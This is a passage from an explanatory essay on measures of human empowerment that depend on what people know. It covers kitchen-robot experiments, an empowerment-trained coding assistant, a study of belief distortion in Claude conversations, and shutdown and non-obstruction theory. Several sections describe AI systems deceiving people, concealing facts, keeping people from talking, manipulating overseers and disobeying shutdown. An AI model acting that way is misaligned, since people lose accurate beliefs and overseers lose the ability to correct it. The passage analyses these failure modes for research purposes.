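B is a lower bound on goal revelation, which is the information an observer gets about a person's goal. It is calculated from human power. Suppose there are N equally likely goals and no course of events satisfies two of them. If the person attains their goal with average probability c, an observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever they got is right at least that often. Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing, turns this success rate into a minimum amount of information about the goal. With two goals and a 90 per cent success rate, B is about 0.53 bits, while goal revelation in the interface example was 0.9 bits.

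Directed information measures how much a person's actions affect the events that follow them. A person's goal can influence events only through their actions, so events cannot reveal more about the goal than the actions pass on. Empowerment is at least as high as directed information because it takes the maximum over possible behaviours, including the person's actual behaviour.

At the panel, the measures in the chain separate the three people one at a time. The uninformed person here presses buttons at random.

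| | Informed person | Uninformed person | Misinformed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human power (ζ = 2) | 3 bits | −3 bits | minus infinity |
| Floor B | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Goal revelation | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Directed information | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Empowerment | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Subjective empowerment | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |

High human power therefore guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but empowerment can be high even when human power is low, as in the example of the board of useless switches.

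Goal revelation is 0 for the uninformed person because they would behave the same way whichever door they wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this aliasing, and point out that if a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, watching the person can reveal at most 1 bit about their goal. Aliasing can also occur when the person is well informed, because two goals may have the same best action.

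They also compared the measures in 50,000 simulated states, 50 in each of 1,000 random environments. In every state, a simulated person chose one of eight actions, each of which led to one of five outcomes with randomly generated probabilities. Each outcome was also a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve their goal. The chain held in every state. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274.

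The measures often ranked different states highest. Empowerment and goal revelation had the same top state out of 50 in 57.8 per cent of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did in 41.8 per cent. Their rankings were usually close, however. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. Agreement fell in larger environments.

The simulated people knew the probabilities, chose perfectly and had no useless outcomes to control, so these disagreements occurred even in favourable conditions. Ignorance would presumably widen the gap between empowerment and human power, but the simulation did not test this.

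Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also offer a lower bound that can be calculated from records of real use. It needs the share of attempts in which people get what they were pursuing, and the average number of goals that each attempt satisfies, whether or not the person wanted them. The bound measures how far the success rate differs from chance. For the panel, it gives 3 bits for the informed person, 0 for the uninformed person and about 0.19 for the misinformed person, whose success rate is worse than chance. Users therefore have to check whether the success rate is above or below chance. The method doesn't require a prediction of how people would pursue goals they don't have, but someone must record what each person was trying to do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the bound for monitoring but warn against using it to train an AI, because the measurement becomes unreliable when a system is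 rewarded for scoring well on it.

### Awareness, know-how and understanding

Subjective empowerment reflects what a person is aware of. Dotty wrongly believes that the only door is locked, so she expects the same result from pushing it as from standing still, and her subjective empowerment is 0. The measure also falls when a person lacks know-how and knows that they lack it. Maisy thinks every ten-digit number is equally unlikely to open the safe, so her subjective empowerment is also 0 bits. But the measure cannot distinguish someone who knows how to do something from someone who wrongly believes that they know how.

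The human power metric reflects know-how through its effect on what a person would achieve. With a good human model, Maisy has almost no capability to open the safe, and telling her the combination raises it to nearly 1. Awareness matters only if it changes what the person does. If the model predicts that Dotty would not try the unlocked door, her capability to leave is 0, the same as if the door were locked. Standard reachability distinguishes the two cases, since it would be 1 for Dotty and 0 for someone locked in.

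Predicted success is not quite know-how, because people can be predictably lucky. If the right number happened to be the first one Maisy would try, her capability would be 1. Adding up many goals partly protects against this. Someone who invents a theory about which of the panel's buttons opens which door has one chance in 40,320 of being right about all eight.

Unlike uniform strategies, a human model can also represent a person who knows how to pick up a spider but cannot bring themselves to do it. If the model predicts that they would back away even when their goal was to hold the spider, their capability for that goal is close to 0.

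Neither method requires the person to understand what they are doing. Suppose a patient takes a tablet every morning because the label says to, and it reliably lowers their blood pressure. Their capability to lower their blood pressure is close to 1, even if they have no idea what the tablet does or that it could damage their kidneys. This is reasonable for many purposes, since most drivers could not explain how a gearbox works, but less so if we want to know whether the patient knows enough to decide about the treatment. Human power is calculated by assuming a goal and predicting how well the person would pursue it, so it leaves out whether they know enough to choose between goals.

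More detailed goals help a little. A designer could add "lower blood pressure with healthy kidneys" to the list. If the tablets were harmful, the patient's capability to attain that goal would be low, which would show that they were heading for a bad result. But if the tablets happened to be harmless, the patient's capability would be high for both goals, whether they had read about the risk and accepted it or had never heard of it.

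## What happened when such measures were tested?

Researchers have barely tested knowledge-sensitive measures, which are option measures whose value depends on what a person knows, believes or would actually do. The closest test used simulated people in a simulated kitchen. Two other studies looked at real people, but one trained a coding assistant without checking what its users understood, and the other searched for false beliefs without scoring anyone's options.

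### Side effects on what people know

Research on side effects began with physical damage, such as broken vases. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, extended it to changes in people's minds. They define an epistemic effect as a change, caused by a series of actions, in what people or machines know or believe, and call it a side effect if the objective did not explicitly ask for it. For example, someone might eat the chocolate cake in the fridge while you still expect to have it after dinner, or change your password so that you no longer know how to get into your account.

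Under this definition, a belief must be true to count as knowledge, so people can lose knowledge without changing their minds. If someone eats the cake in your fridge without you noticing, you still believe it's there, but you no longer know it. An AI that rewires the eight-button panel overnight takes away the informed person's knowledge in the same way.

An AI can create false beliefs by stating something untrue, by doing something that leads onlookers to a wrong conclusion, or by secretly changing the world so that old beliefs become false. It can also cause ignorance, such as by moving objects to places nobody else knows about. Even the robot itself may no longer know exactly where things are if it clears a table by throwing everything over its shoulder.

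True beliefs can also do harm. In one example, set during a pandemic, Bob believes that the mall is closed and that it would be safe to visit if it were open. His virtual assistant correctly tells him that it is open. He goes there and catches the disease, because he now knows the mall is open but still wrongly believes it is safe.

In *Epistemic Side Effects*, a talk on the same work, McIlraith (2023) argues that these side effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because they are harder to detect. We can't see someone's beliefs the way we can see a broken vase. For example, a driver whose passenger says "turn right" may wrongly infer that the passenger has checked for cyclists, and nobody will notice the mistake until the car turns.

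### Why the value of a state is not enough

Klassen and colleagues consider a robot that finishes its work before a person starts theirs. The robot sees the whole state, but the person sees only part of it. To make the robot considerate, they give it a bonus that depends on how well the person is expected to do afterwards. In earlier work, they calculated this bonus from a state-value function, V(s), which is the total reward the person can expect starting from state s.

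This works only if the person sees the whole state, because only then can we predict from the state what they will do. Suppose a robot has moved the plates to another cupboard, and two people each want a plate. The one who watched the robot goes straight to the right cupboard, while the one who was out of the room searches the old cupboard first. The state of the kitchen is the same for both, but their expected rewards differ, so the state has no single value.

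The history-state value function, V(h, s), solves this problem by including h, the history of everything the person has observed and done so far. The history determines how the person will behave, and the state determines how the world will respond. The single-press formula for the panel uses history and state in the same way.

With r as the robot's original reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state z, the changed reward is:

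New reward = α₁ × r(s, a, z), if the robot has not finished

New reward = α₁ × r(s, a, z) + γ × α₂ × E[V(h, z)], if z is the state in which the robot finishes

The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much the robot's task and the person's prospects count, and γ is the discount factor. The robot doesn't know what the person wants, so E averages over the value functions the person might have. The bonus is therefore similar to attainable utility averaged over several possible goals, except that it measures the person's prospects and uses the policy the person would follow instead of the best one.

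This reward gives the robot a reason both to help and to avoid harm. Designers who only want it to avoid harm can cap the bonus at the value the person could have expected at the start. With the cap, the robot would lose reward for rewiring an informed person's panel but gain nothing by explaining the wiring to an uninformed person.

*Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (2022), a workshop version of the paper, suggests that the robot could get the value functions it needs by simulating the person. The robot would guess at many possible reward functions, train a simulated person on each one using only what a real person could see, and record how well each does. But training tends to produce simulated people who make good use of what they see, so this method would probably miss people who give up early or overlook the obvious.

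### Five experiments in a kitchen

The kitchen is a small grid with an oven, a fridge and two cupboards, one in the corner and one on the right. The robot has to cook a meal, and the person later needs to use the fridge. The person cannot see into closed cupboards or watch the robot at work. Whoever takes an action loses 1 point, and no action has a random result.

Klassen and colleagues gave the person a fixed policy in each experiment, while the robot learned its own policy by trial and error. They compared their method with an unmodified robot whose only goal was its meal. They also compared it with a robot that received a bonus for the person's prospects, calculated as if the person could see everything. This second robot works much as attainable utility would if we applied it to the person, because it assumes the person always knows where things are.

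In experiments A, B and C, the cooking utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs both for its meal and can leave them in either cupboard afterwards. The person wants either the utensils or the dishes, and the robot considers the two equally likely. The person expects each to be in its original cupboard.

The unmodified robot put everything in the corner cupboard because that was quickest. The robot that assumed the person could see everything put it all in the right-hand cupboard, which someone who knew where to look could reach in fewer steps. The robot using the new method returned each item to its original place and lost 4 points by doing so.

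The table gives the points the person lost because of what the robot had done. The symbol ∞ means that the person never finished.

| Experiment | The person's situation | New method | Unmodified robot | Robot that assumes the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wants the dishes, and will search both cupboards | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| B | wants the utensils, and will search both cupboards | 0 | 0 | 1 |
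| C | wants the dishes, but will search only one cupboard | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
| D | cannot see that the floor is wet | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| E | does not know about food that has expired | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Experiment C shows how much the outcome can depend on a person's habits. The dishes were still in the kitchen, a few steps away, but the person looked only in the right-hand cupboard and didn't find them. Someone who searched both cupboards would have. The robot using the new method didn't know that the person would search only one cupboard, but it avoided the problem because putting things back works for anyone who expects to find them there. The other considerate robot also scored 0 in C, but only because the person wanted the dishes. If the same person had wanted the utensils, they would have searched the corner cupboard and never found the utensils.

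In experiment D, a sign in the middle of the kitchen warns that the floor is wet. A robot that takes the shortest route knocks the sign over. The person then assumes that the floor is dry, slips and loses 10 points. Only the robot using the new method went around the sign, and it lost 2 points by doing so. According to the workshop version, the other considerate robot knocked the sign over because it assumed that the person could see the wet floor and so didn't need the sign.

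In experiment E, the right-hand cupboard contains expired food. If the robot leaves the door open, the person sees the food but can't see that it has expired. The person loses 3 points for fetching it and another 5 for getting sick. With the new method, the robot used one step to close the cupboard, which protected the person by hiding the fact that there was food inside.

These results also depend on the weights. In the experiments, the robot's own points had a weight of 1 (α₁) and the person's had a weight of 4.01 (α₂). If the robot left everything in the corner cupboard, the person would lose 7 points if they wanted the dishes and nothing if they wanted the utensils, or 3.5 on average. Multiplying by 4.01 gives about 14, which is more than the 4 points the robot loses by putting things back. With equal weights, the robot would have compared 3.5 points with 4, and returning everything to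 its place would not have been worthwhile.

Klassen and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and designed each one to illustrate a property of the method. They wrote the person's possible policies by hand and gave them to the robot, so the experiments show that the bonus works when the robot has a good idea of how people behave, but not that a robot could learn this itself. The person never watched the robot, so no experiment covered the false conclusions people draw from watching a machine.

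The method also doesn't explicitly represent beliefs, which affect the bonus only through the person's policy. It therefore doesn't penalise a false belief that never leaves the person worse off. It can't easily represent someone whose goal is just to find something out, such as where an object is.

### Later work with explicit beliefs

Klassen and colleagues listed several open problems, including how to model beliefs explicitly, how to decide which epistemic side effects an AI should avoid, and how to make the models more like real people, who forget things and fail to draw obvious conclusions. Klassen, Muise and McIlraith addressed the first in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences* (2023). They built a planner, a program that searches for a series of actions that will reach a goal. Their planner also tries to satisfy as many preferences as it can about what each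 agent ends up believing.

In Grapevine, one of the test problems, each agent starts with a secret. Agents can move around and make true or false announcements, and an agent believes an announcement unless it contradicts something they already believe. In the largest version, with eight agents, the planner needed 7 steps to reach the goal when it was given no preferences about beliefs. When it was given preferences for agents to have true beliefs, it found a 32-step plan that satisfied 60 of the 128 preferences. At most 64 could be satisfied, because half of the preferences contradict the other half.

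The planner could spread errors nearly as well. When Klassen and colleagues told it to prefer false beliefs, it found a 27-step plan that satisfied 52 of the 128 preferences. Representing beliefs explicitly thus lets a designer penalise false ones directly, but the designer has to choose the preferences. The tests also gave every fact the same weight, whether or not anyone needed it to act, so such a planner would treat the location of a fire exit and the colour of its door as equally important.

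Klassen's other listed publications, the newest from 2024, include work on fairness over time and on learning from uncertain information, but no larger version of the kitchen experiments.

### A coding assistant that writes the predictable parts

Researchers can test empowerment outside small grids with AI coding assistants, which many programmers already use to suggest what to type next. These assistants often suggest a long block of code with one wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, first released in 2025 and presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, describes an attempt to train an assistant that stops before it reaches a decision the programmer should make.

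The researchers started with 4,138 programming problems and one attempted solution to each. They cut each program off at a random point and asked a language model how probable the rest of it was, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. They then kept the longest continuation that satisfied:

−log₂ p(continuation | program so far) < η

The threshold η (eta) sets how predictable the continuation has to be. The assistant was trained to suggest exactly this continuation and then stop. The language model was given only the program so far, not the problem the program was meant to solve, so it could assign high probability only to text that would be likely whatever the programmer was trying to do.

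The link with empowerment comes from a simple inequality. Effective empowerment, the information that a person's actual actions carry about the future, cannot exceed the entropy of those actions:

I(action; future) ≤ H(action)

If we can predict what someone will type, its entropy H is low, and typing it gives them little influence over the finished program. The assistant types these predictable parts and leaves the less predictable ones to the person. But H is only an upper limit on the person's influence. A beginner who doesn't know which command to use is also hard to predict, so high entropy can reflect confusion as well as control.

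In the first tests, a language model played the programmer. It wrote up to ten tokens at a time and accepted or rejected each suggestion. The researchers set η to 0.32, so the assistant learned from continuations that had at least an 80 per cent chance of being right. They compared this assistant with untrained assistants and others trained to suggest a fixed or random number of tokens. The table shows the share of 554 competition problems the simulated programmer solved.

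| Assistant model | Gemma as programmer: empowerment training | Gemma: best alternative | Llama as programmer: empowerment training | Llama: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empowerment training gave the best result in all six comparisons, but the standard errors are about two percentage points, so the lead of 21.8 over 19.8 per cent could be chance. The share of suggestions the programmer accepted was a poor guide to how much they helped. With Llama as both programmer and assistant, the programmer accepted 54 per cent of the suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens and solved 15.6 per cent of the problems. With the empowerment-trained assistant, it accepted only 32 per cent of the suggestions but solved 28.2 per cent of the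 problems.

In each case, the model that played the programmer had also written the solutions used to train the assistants. The assistants had therefore learned to predict the habits of the same programmer they later helped, which is easier than predicting a stranger's.

Eighteen people then tried the assistant. Each worked on one of two short Python problems, such as tracking a player on a grid with lava squares. They spent 25 minutes on it alone, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One had the empowerment training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

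Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the empowerment-trained assistant more, a result unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other assistant, and people accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other's. They later deleted an average of 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion from the empowerment-trained assistant and 12.9 from the other. But the other assistant's suggestions were nearly twice as long, so the lower figure does not mean that a smaller share of the text was wrong.

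The assistant in this study was also much less cautious than the one in the simulations. After a pilot study, the researchers set η to 4, which allows a continuation with a total probability of only about 6 per cent. Over 20 tokens, that averages 87 per cent per token.

The study did not measure what users understood. Participants answered a questionnaire about which assistant was more relevant, which needed more deletions and which they would rather use, with space for notes. It did not test whether they could explain the finished program, find a fault in it or extend it without help. The reported results also omit whether participants solved the problem. They had already spent 25 minutes on it before they used the first assistant, which would have made it hard to tell what they learned from either one.

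In a summary for general readers, the conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* interprets the result as showing that people like an assistant that does the easy tasks and leaves them the interesting work. That may well be right, but it assumes that people know their options when the assistant stops. An assistant that suggests only what a person was already likely to write will seldom show them a method they had never heard of. It stops at similar points for an expert and a beginner, although the expert may be choosing between five approaches and the beginner may know of only one.

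### False beliefs in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Unlike empowerment and reachable-state metrics, this definition does not depend on how many options the person has. A prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values can be empowered in this sense, while a deceived millionaire is not.

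At the panel, this definition identifies the misinformed person but probably not the uninformed one, who believes nothing false. Subjective empowerment identifies the uninformed person instead.

Sharma and colleagues applied the definition to 1.5 million conversations people had with the AI model Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team could not see what users really believed or valued, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has severe potential to distort someone's view of reality if, for example, the AI confirms a delusion or makes up information.

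A small model first removed conversations that were apparently irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of distortion. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of those given by people. That is a lenient test, because a model that always chose "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The small model kept almost 90 per cent of the conversations that had moderate or severe ratings.

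The researchers found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, they found signs that a user had adopted a false belief, such as acting on a conspiracy theory that the AI had endorsed. They consider this a minimum because people who hold a false belief seldom say that it is false.

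Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those on healthcare, but in less than 1 per cent of those on software. Often the user suggested a false claim, the AI agreed, sometimes emphatically, and the user then built on the answer. The AI seldom invented the claim itself.

A separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations included users' ratings. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion, and to conversations with signs that they had adopted a false belief. Their ratings were well below average only when they showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, which often included saying they regretted it.

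We would expect this of misinformed people, who can't tell that anything is wrong until a door opens. It also limits what we can learn from the coding study, whose clearest result was that people preferred one assistant. That preference isn't evidence that they understood their programs, though there's no particular reason to think those 18 people were misled, since distortion is much rarer in conversations about software.

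In the rated sample, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. New versions of Claude came out during that time, but different people may also have chosen to leave ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

### Measuring beliefs directly

Sharma and colleagues inferred people's beliefs from what they typed and did not ask them directly, as researchers can in an experiment. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), 488 people sought advice from an AI that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some of them used an interface called DISARM, which pointed out the AI's manipulative tactics as they talked. These participants' beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the AI's objective than those of people without the interface. The study did not calculate anyone's options,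 but it shows that researchers can measure how an AI changes people's beliefs in a controlled setting.

Nobody has combined such a measurement with an option measure. A basic test could use something like the eight-button panel. Researchers would ask people what they think each button does, tell them which door to open, and record how often they succeed. They could then check whether a knowledge-sensitive score predicts success better than ordinary empowerment does, and whether an AI trained to raise the score leaves people with more accurate beliefs. So far, the evidence that such a score tracks what people know comes from simulated people whose behaviour the researchers chose.

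There is also no test in a large environment. The coding assistant worked with real programs, but it was trained using the predictability of text, without a model of what the programmer knew. The kitchen method accounted for the person's limited view, but the kitchen had only two cupboards, and one person used it after the robot had left. In a real house, several people who had seen different things would come and go while the robot worked, and it would have to keep track of what each person expected to find.

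## Would a knowledge-sensitive measure reward changing what people believe?

If a person's score depends on their beliefs, an AI trained to raise the score is rewarded for changing those beliefs in ways that raise it. Often this will mean teaching people something useful. But the formulas do not require the new beliefs to be true, and sometimes giving a person a false belief or hiding a fact from them raises the score more than telling them the truth.

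### Teaching and false confidence

Explaining the wiring of the eight-button panel to the uninformed person raises their human power from −3 to 3 bits and their subjective empowerment from 0 to 3 bits. Ordinary empowerment would not reward the explanation. Heitzig and Potham expect an AI that maximises human power to provide useful information and teach useful skills, though they call this an intuition and have not proved it.

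Human power rewards success, whether or not it comes from understanding. The AI can therefore raise the misinformed person's power from minus infinity to 3 bits either by correcting the labels or by rewiring the panel so that the wrong labels become right. Rewiring is much like designing an interface to work the way people expect, and it does no harm here, but the person never learns that they were mistaken.

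Subjective empowerment also rewards a false sense of control. Convincing labels would raise it to 3 bits even on an unpowered panel whose buttons do nothing. Similarly, if the arrow in the maze that Wilson and colleagues used pointed at random but the agent trusted it, seeing the arrow would raise the agent's subjective empowerment to about 1.585 bits, although its chance of finding the cheese would remain one half.

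This measure can even discourage an AI from correcting a mistake. The misinformed person starts with 3 bits of subjective empowerment. If the AI tells them only that every label is wrong, they learn that each button opens one of the seven other doors, and their subjective empowerment falls to about 0.19 bits. Yet their chance of opening the door they want rises from zero to one in seven, and their human power rises from minus infinity to about −2.6 bits.

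Human power is calculated from what actions actually do, so merely feeling in control does not raise it. False confidence can still raise it by changing what someone does. Suppose a student has a 30 per cent chance of getting into a university, but would not apply if they knew the chance was so low. Their capability to get in is 0.3 if an AI lets them believe the chance is 80 per cent, but 0 if it tells them the truth. A failed application lowers the score only if it reduces the student's chances of attaining other goals.

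### Facts that people might misuse

Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that could give someone the means to harm themselves. If the robot values the person's future power, it weighs the power they would gain now against the power they would lose if they came to harm. It hands over the means only if it thinks the person will most probably not harm themselves. Knowledge, such as the code to a locked medicine cabinet, can be one of these means, so the same calculation can give an AI a reason to withhold a fact.

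The robot would be even more reluctant to give someone the means to harm others, because the total across people gives extra weight to those with little power. A parameter ξ (xi) sets how much extra weight they get. Heitzig and Potham prove that if one person's power falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to k other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for it, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ at 2, that limit is three people. The robot would therefore keep a secret if revealing it would reduce one person's power from 1 bit to 0, however much power it would give three others who started with 1 bit each.

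An AI might also hide facts that nobody would misuse. In the earlier menu example, a person's power was highest with six choices, so an AI with a list of 100 would have a reason not to mention the other 94. The kitchen robot similarly closed the cupboard on the expired food. Such concealment may be considerate, but it relies on the AI's prediction of what the person would do with the information. A person who doesn't know the AI is withholding something can't correct a wrong prediction.

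Subjective empowerment gives no reason to hide a dangerous option, because it does not depend on how the person would use the option.

### Easier choices and more predictable people

Heitzig and Potham note that their robot would have an incentive to bring about situations with a higher β, in which people are more likely to choose well. In the menu example with 100 choices, raising β from 2 to 5 increases a person's power from −1.05 bits to about 5.2 bits.

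A quieter room or a night's sleep might raise β. But the AI could also steer the person into a routine where they rarely face difficult choices. If the human model predicts fewer mistakes in that routine, the score can rise even though the person's judgement is no better.

Effective empowerment gives some protection against this, because making people more predictable lowers the highest score they could have.

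The AI's model of people can also be too favourable. Heitzig and Potham warn that how the model is trained, or which possible goals are chosen, could produce "convenient" but inaccurate results and lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. An AI that overestimated how well people cope would give them high scores without helping them.

### A false belief that helps both neighbours

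Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might give people incorrect beliefs about each other's behaviour if correct beliefs would make them less able to attain their goals. They expect this in some coordination games, where the best choice depends on what others choose, and in social dilemmas, but have not analysed it formally. In a 2025 paper, they had already listed "strategic manipulation of human beliefs" as a possible effect. Both papers leave open whether such manipulation is undesirable, since it would occur only when it increased total human power.

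For example, suppose Ana and Ben live beside a river that will flood tonight, and each wants a dry house in the morning. Each can either work on the flood bank they share or put sandbags at their own door, and neither can see what the other is doing. Together they can raise the bank enough to keep most of the water out. One person working on the bank alone can only make the flood shallower, which helps a house with sandbags much more than one without. The table gives each neighbour's chance of a dry house.

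| What this neighbour does | The other works on the bank | The other stays at their own door |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the bank | 80% | 30% |
| Puts sandbags at their own door | 90% | 20% |

Each neighbour does best by doing the opposite of the other. Suppose each goes to the bank half the time and knows that the other does too. Either choice then gives a 55 per cent chance of a dry house, so neither can do better by changing plans.

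Now an AI tells each of them that the other will stay at home. Each then expects a 30 per cent chance of a dry house from working on the bank, against 20 per cent otherwise. So both work on the bank, and their false beliefs leave them better off, each with an 80 per cent chance of a dry house. If a dry house were the only goal and speed did not matter, each neighbour's human power would rise from about −1.73 bits to −0.64.

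This would change if Ana found out that Ben was at the bank. She could then raise her own chance to 90 per cent by going home, which would leave Ben with 30 per cent. The AI therefore has a reason to keep them from talking that night.

Measures that ignore knowledge can reward this lie too. Ana's reachability score assumes that she takes her best action and that Ben takes his predicted one. If the AI deceives Ben into going to the bank, Ana's score rises from 0.55 to 0.9. The formula ignores Ana's beliefs, but Ben's beliefs affect what he does and therefore what Ana can reach.

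### A penalty on false beliefs about other people

To discourage such lies, Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty based on how much people's beliefs about each other's behaviour differ from what the robot's model predicts. They expect the penalty to also encourage the robot to share its model with people.

One suitable formula is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits when two sets of probabilities match and 1 bit when they have no possible outcome in common. In the flood example, each neighbour is sure that the other is at home when the other is at the bank, so the divergence is 1 bit for each. The lie raised each neighbour's power by about 1.08 bits. If the AI subtracts the penalty from each person's power, the penalty has to be weighted by more than 1.08 to stop the lie. Even with this penalty, an AI would still deceive people if the gain were large enough.

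The penalty does not work at all when a lie leads people to act as it made them expect. Suppose the bank can now hold only if both neighbours work on it. If they do, each has an 80 per cent chance of a dry house, but a neighbour who works there alone has no chance. A neighbour who stays at home and uses sandbags has a 50 per cent chance whatever the other does. If each expects the other to stay at home, both stay at home, and both are right. The AI then tells each of them that the other has promised to go to the bank. Neither has, but both go, and each is now right about what the other is doing. The divergence is 0, so the AI incurs no penalty for the lie.

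In this second version, an honest AI could do just as well by putting the neighbours in touch, because once each expects the other at the bank, neither has a reason to leave. In the first version, talking would not be enough. Each could still gain by slipping home, so they would need a promise they could not break.

The penalty covers only beliefs about other people, so it would not stop an AI from lying about the panel's wiring. An AI can also reduce the penalty without telling anyone the truth, by getting people to behave as others already expect.

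A broader penalty on all false beliefs would still permit some forms of influence. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that selective disclosure can change someone's decisions "while every disclosed fact remains true". A patient who hears about the risks of one operation, but not those of the alternative, may choose differently without believing anything false.

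### Turner's non-obstruction test

In 2020 Alex Turner, who had co-written the work on attainable utility, proposed comparing what people could achieve with an AI switched on and with it switched off. The AI is non-obstructive if it does not leave a person worse off for any goal they might have:

V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off) for every goal P in S

Here S is a set of possible goals, and V is the value the person would get by pursuing goal P. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe the idea as checking what would happen if people changed their minds.

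V depends on a human policy function, which gives the plan a person would follow for each goal. This function serves the same purpose as the human model in the human power metric. Turner intended it to reflect people's real mental abilities, so that tricking someone into a bad plan counts against the AI. In one of Turner's examples, a person asks an AI for help choosing shoes and ends up with blue ones whatever they originally wanted. That AI probably manipulated the person, and it obstructed anyone who would have preferred another colour.

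Turner concludes that non-obstruction rules out harmful manipulation, because such manipulation makes the person worse off for at least one goal in S. At the panel, secretly swapping the labels would fail the test, since it reduces an informed person's chance of opening each door from 1 to 0. But the flood lie passes if S contains only the goal of a dry house, because it raises both neighbours' chances. It would fail if S also contained the goal of knowing where one's neighbour is. The test excludes only manipulation that harms a goal included in S.

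Joe Collman objected that non-obstruction can forbid useful information. Suppose a person cannot yet tell whether they want P or Q, so they would follow the same plan for either. That plan achieves 100 per cent of what is possible for Q but only 40 per cent for P. The AI knows of another plan that would achieve 99 per cent for Q and, say, 90 per cent for P. Most people would want to hear about it. But if they switched plans and turned out to want Q, they would get slightly less than they would have without the AI, so non-obstruction forbids the AI to tell them.

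Turner suggested allowing a small margin. If the AI had to preserve only 98 per cent of what the person could otherwise achieve, it could mention the new plan, but it still could not mention a plan that achieved 90 per cent for both goals.

Collman also argued that the test gives little protection if the human policy function assumes people pursue their goals well. An AI could then put people in a position where any mistake would be disastrous and still pass, because the calculation leaves out human mistakes. The standard option measures have the same fault, because they are calculated as if people always take the best action.

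Turner replied that non-obstruction was meant as a conceptual frame for understanding why we want AI systems that accept correction, not as a rule for choosing actions. Turner also considered the values extremely hard to calculate. The reply is reasonable, since an idea can clarify what we want without being a method for achieving it. But Collman's objection still matters to anyone who wants to train an AI on such a test.

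The human power metric avoids the first objection because it adds goals together. If P and Q are the only goals, the new plan raises the person's power from about 0.21 bits to 0.84, so the AI has a reason to mention it. But an AI maximizing this metric can also sacrifice the one goal a person actually has for several they will never have.

### Keeping the overseer vigilant

Carey and Everitt study a simpler situation, in which a person can ask an AI to shut down. The AI first acts, possibly in a way that influences the person. The person then decides whether to request shutdown, and the AI decides whether to obey. Carey and Everitt call the person vigilant if they always request shutdown when it is needed:

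If E[U | I] < E[U if the AI shuts down | I], the person requests shutdown

U is the value of the outcome to the person, I is the information they have, and E is the average over what might happen given that information. The average uses the AI's actual policy, so someone who wrongly trusts a harmful AI does not count as vigilant just because continuing seems safe to them. A person who knows nothing can still be vigilant by always requesting shutdown, but with more information about the AI's plans they need to request it less often.

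The running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Suppose conversation is worth 1 to half of its users and −1 to the other half, and shutdown is worth 0. If the chatbot manipulates no one and shuts down when asked, vigilant users who dislike it leave, and the average value is 1/2. If it charms everyone into staying, the average is 0.

Carey and Everitt call an AI non-obstructive if it does at least as well for the person as shutting down would. They prove that an AI obeys shutdown requests and keeps the person vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change to the person's values and behaviour that leaves them vigilant. The theorem adds to Turner's comparison of outcomes the requirement that the person be able to recognise when to stop the AI. A chatbot that tricked users into making the wrong request and then did the opposite could give every user the right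 outcome, but it would still fail because it does not obey. It would also obstruct anyone who simply wanted to be obeyed.

Vigilance does not rule out all manipulation. Carey and Everitt note that an AI could still influence people's moods, preferences or instructions about other matters, provided its effects were good overall. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The flood lie is also compatible with vigilance, because a neighbour who wants a dry house has no reason to stop an AI that makes that more likely. An AI could also make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would do harm, so Carey and Everitt require, as a third condition, that shutdown not leave the person worse off than a neutral level.

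The definition also depends on what the person truly values, which designers do not know. Carey and Everitt point out that if designers did know, they could simply build an AI to pursue it. As approximations, Carey and Everitt suggest having AI advisers debate a plan's merits or training an AI to explain its plan's consequences.

### Three ways to remove the incentive to mislead

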